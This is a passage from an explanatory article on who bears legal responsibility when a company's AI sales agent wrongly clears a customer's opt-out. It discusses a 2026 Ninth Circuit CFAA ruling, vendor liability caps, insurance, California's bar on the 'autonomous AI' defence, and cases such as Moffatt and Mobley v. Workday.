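A US federal appeals court ruling from August 4, 2026 may seem to support this. Amazon had accused the AI company Perplexity of breaking anti-hacking laws when its shopping assistant used customers' Amazon accounts. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court found that it was probably "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", with the agent's help. By that logic, Delaney changed the record when she asked for quiet customers to be contacted.

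The ruling is narrower than that. It was preliminary, and it interpreted the word "access" in two anti-hacking laws. Perplexity's assistant sent its requests through the user's computer, and the judges said that a more autonomous agent, or one that communicated directly with the website's servers, might lead to a different result. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls it the first federal appeals ruling on such agents, so there is little other guidance yet. The court was choosing between a user and an AI company, and it did not consider an employee whose employer had given an agent her account.

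### What the contracts leave with Cloud Kicks

Cloud Kicks can't use its contract with a vendor against Bosu. Astris Law's *AI agent liability* points out that a vendor's terms bind only the vendor and its customer, and usually leave the customer with the risk of the agent's output. A typical contract caps the vendor's liability at 12 months of fees, according to the commentator Alex Goryachev.

In their 2025 business terms, Salesforce and OpenAI both capped their liability at what the customer had paid over 12 months and excluded lost profits. Salesforce's main agreement based the cap on payments in the previous 12 months for the service that caused the problem. OpenAI based its cap on payments made to OpenAI, and also made the customer responsible for checking the accuracy of the output. The difference matters if the model came as part of the CRM, because Cloud Kicks would then have paid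 OpenAI nothing directly and might have no contract with it.

The cap doesn't matter for one email to Bosu, because the loss is too small to pursue. But suppose the agent cleared 10,000 opt-outs, and the repairs, complaints and fines cost $400,000. If Cloud Kicks pays $60,000 a year for the agent, it can recover at most $60,000 under such a clause, and only if it shows that the vendor broke the contract. Cloud Kicks may do better to claim against the integrator, which built the tool that could edit every field, though the integrator's contract may well contain a cap too.

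Insurance could cover part of the rest. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* reports that Lloyd's of London introduced policies in May 2025 for companies whose customers sue over a faulty AI product. A policy spreads the cost, but an insurer will probably ask what the agent did, so Cloud Kicks would still need its log.

### Is there an accountability gap?

Some lawyers and commentators argue that agents create no gap in accountability, because whoever deploys an agent is already responsible for what it does. Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* (2026) compares an AI agent to a human agent who signs a contract in a company's name, since the company is bound either way. Baker McKenzie's *United States Legal Accountability for AI Agents* (2026) expects American courts and regulators generally to hold the people and companies behind an agent responsible. Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate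 Alibi* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has refused to treat agents as independent actors.

California has put part of this view into law. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that it was unforeseeable, or point to the fault of others. Cloud Kicks, the integrator and the vendor could therefore each argue that the others were at fault, but none could defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own.

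The opposing view is that responsibility assigned on paper can fail in practice because no single party has both the control and the evidence. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* describes the question of responsibility as unsettled in the United States and considers who was best placed to prevent the harm. For Bosu's email, that was probably the integrator, with whom she has no contract. Privacy law has a similar difficulty. It distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. WiredGov's *New ICO ‘Tech Futures’ report on agentic AI* warns that telling them apart may become harder when several companies supply parts of a system.

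In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (October 2026), Hawthorne asked whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. Suppose an agent writes to 100,000 people a year and, despite every sensible precaution, harms one in 10,000. Ten people a year suffer a loss although nobody was careless, and a negligence claim may get them nothing.

This would rarely hurt someone in Bosu's position. Her claim to the discount rests on a promise, so it doesn't matter how careful Cloud Kicks was. The tribunal in Moffatt did require carelessness, but it found some without learning how Air Canada had built or tested its chatbot. If other courts infer it as readily, few customers will be left without a remedy. Hawthorne's problem is more serious for people who have no contract with the company, such as someone whose phone number an agent publishes by mistake.

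The law leaves hardly any gap in accountability between Bosu and Cloud Kicks. She knows whom to complain to, and none of the excuses about autonomous software is likely to work. Getting the money is harder. Moffatt waited 15 months for about CA$800, and most people wouldn't pursue a claim that long for that amount.

The accountability gap in the Cloud Kicks example is real. If a faulty update to a CRM platform cleared opt-outs at 500 companies and cost each of them $4,000, the total damage would be $2 million, but no single company would have much reason to sue, particularly if it couldn't prove that the update was at fault. The vendor would lose some goodwill but little money, even though only the vendor could repair the platform.

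Courts can allow claims against a software vendor as well as the company that deploys its product. In Mobley v. Workday, an American case about software that screens job applicants, Judge Rita Lin allowed discrimination claims against the vendor to proceed on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. AI Standard of Care's *Agentic AI Liability* quotes the judge's view that there is "no meaningful distinction" between software and human decision-makers under discrimination law. The ruling depends on that law and didn't decide who was right. Vendors of sales agents could face similar claims, but Bosu can't count on the theory succeeding.

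Cloud Kicks mostly needs evidence from its suppliers, and it has the most leverage before it signs. It can require the vendor to keep each model version available for testing for a year, and the integrator to hand over every version of the instructions. It can also name one manager who answers for the agent, so that complaints don't go to whoever is named in the history. Before the final payment, it could ask the integrator to have the agent clear an invented customer's opt-out, then show from the log alone that Delaney didn't make the change.
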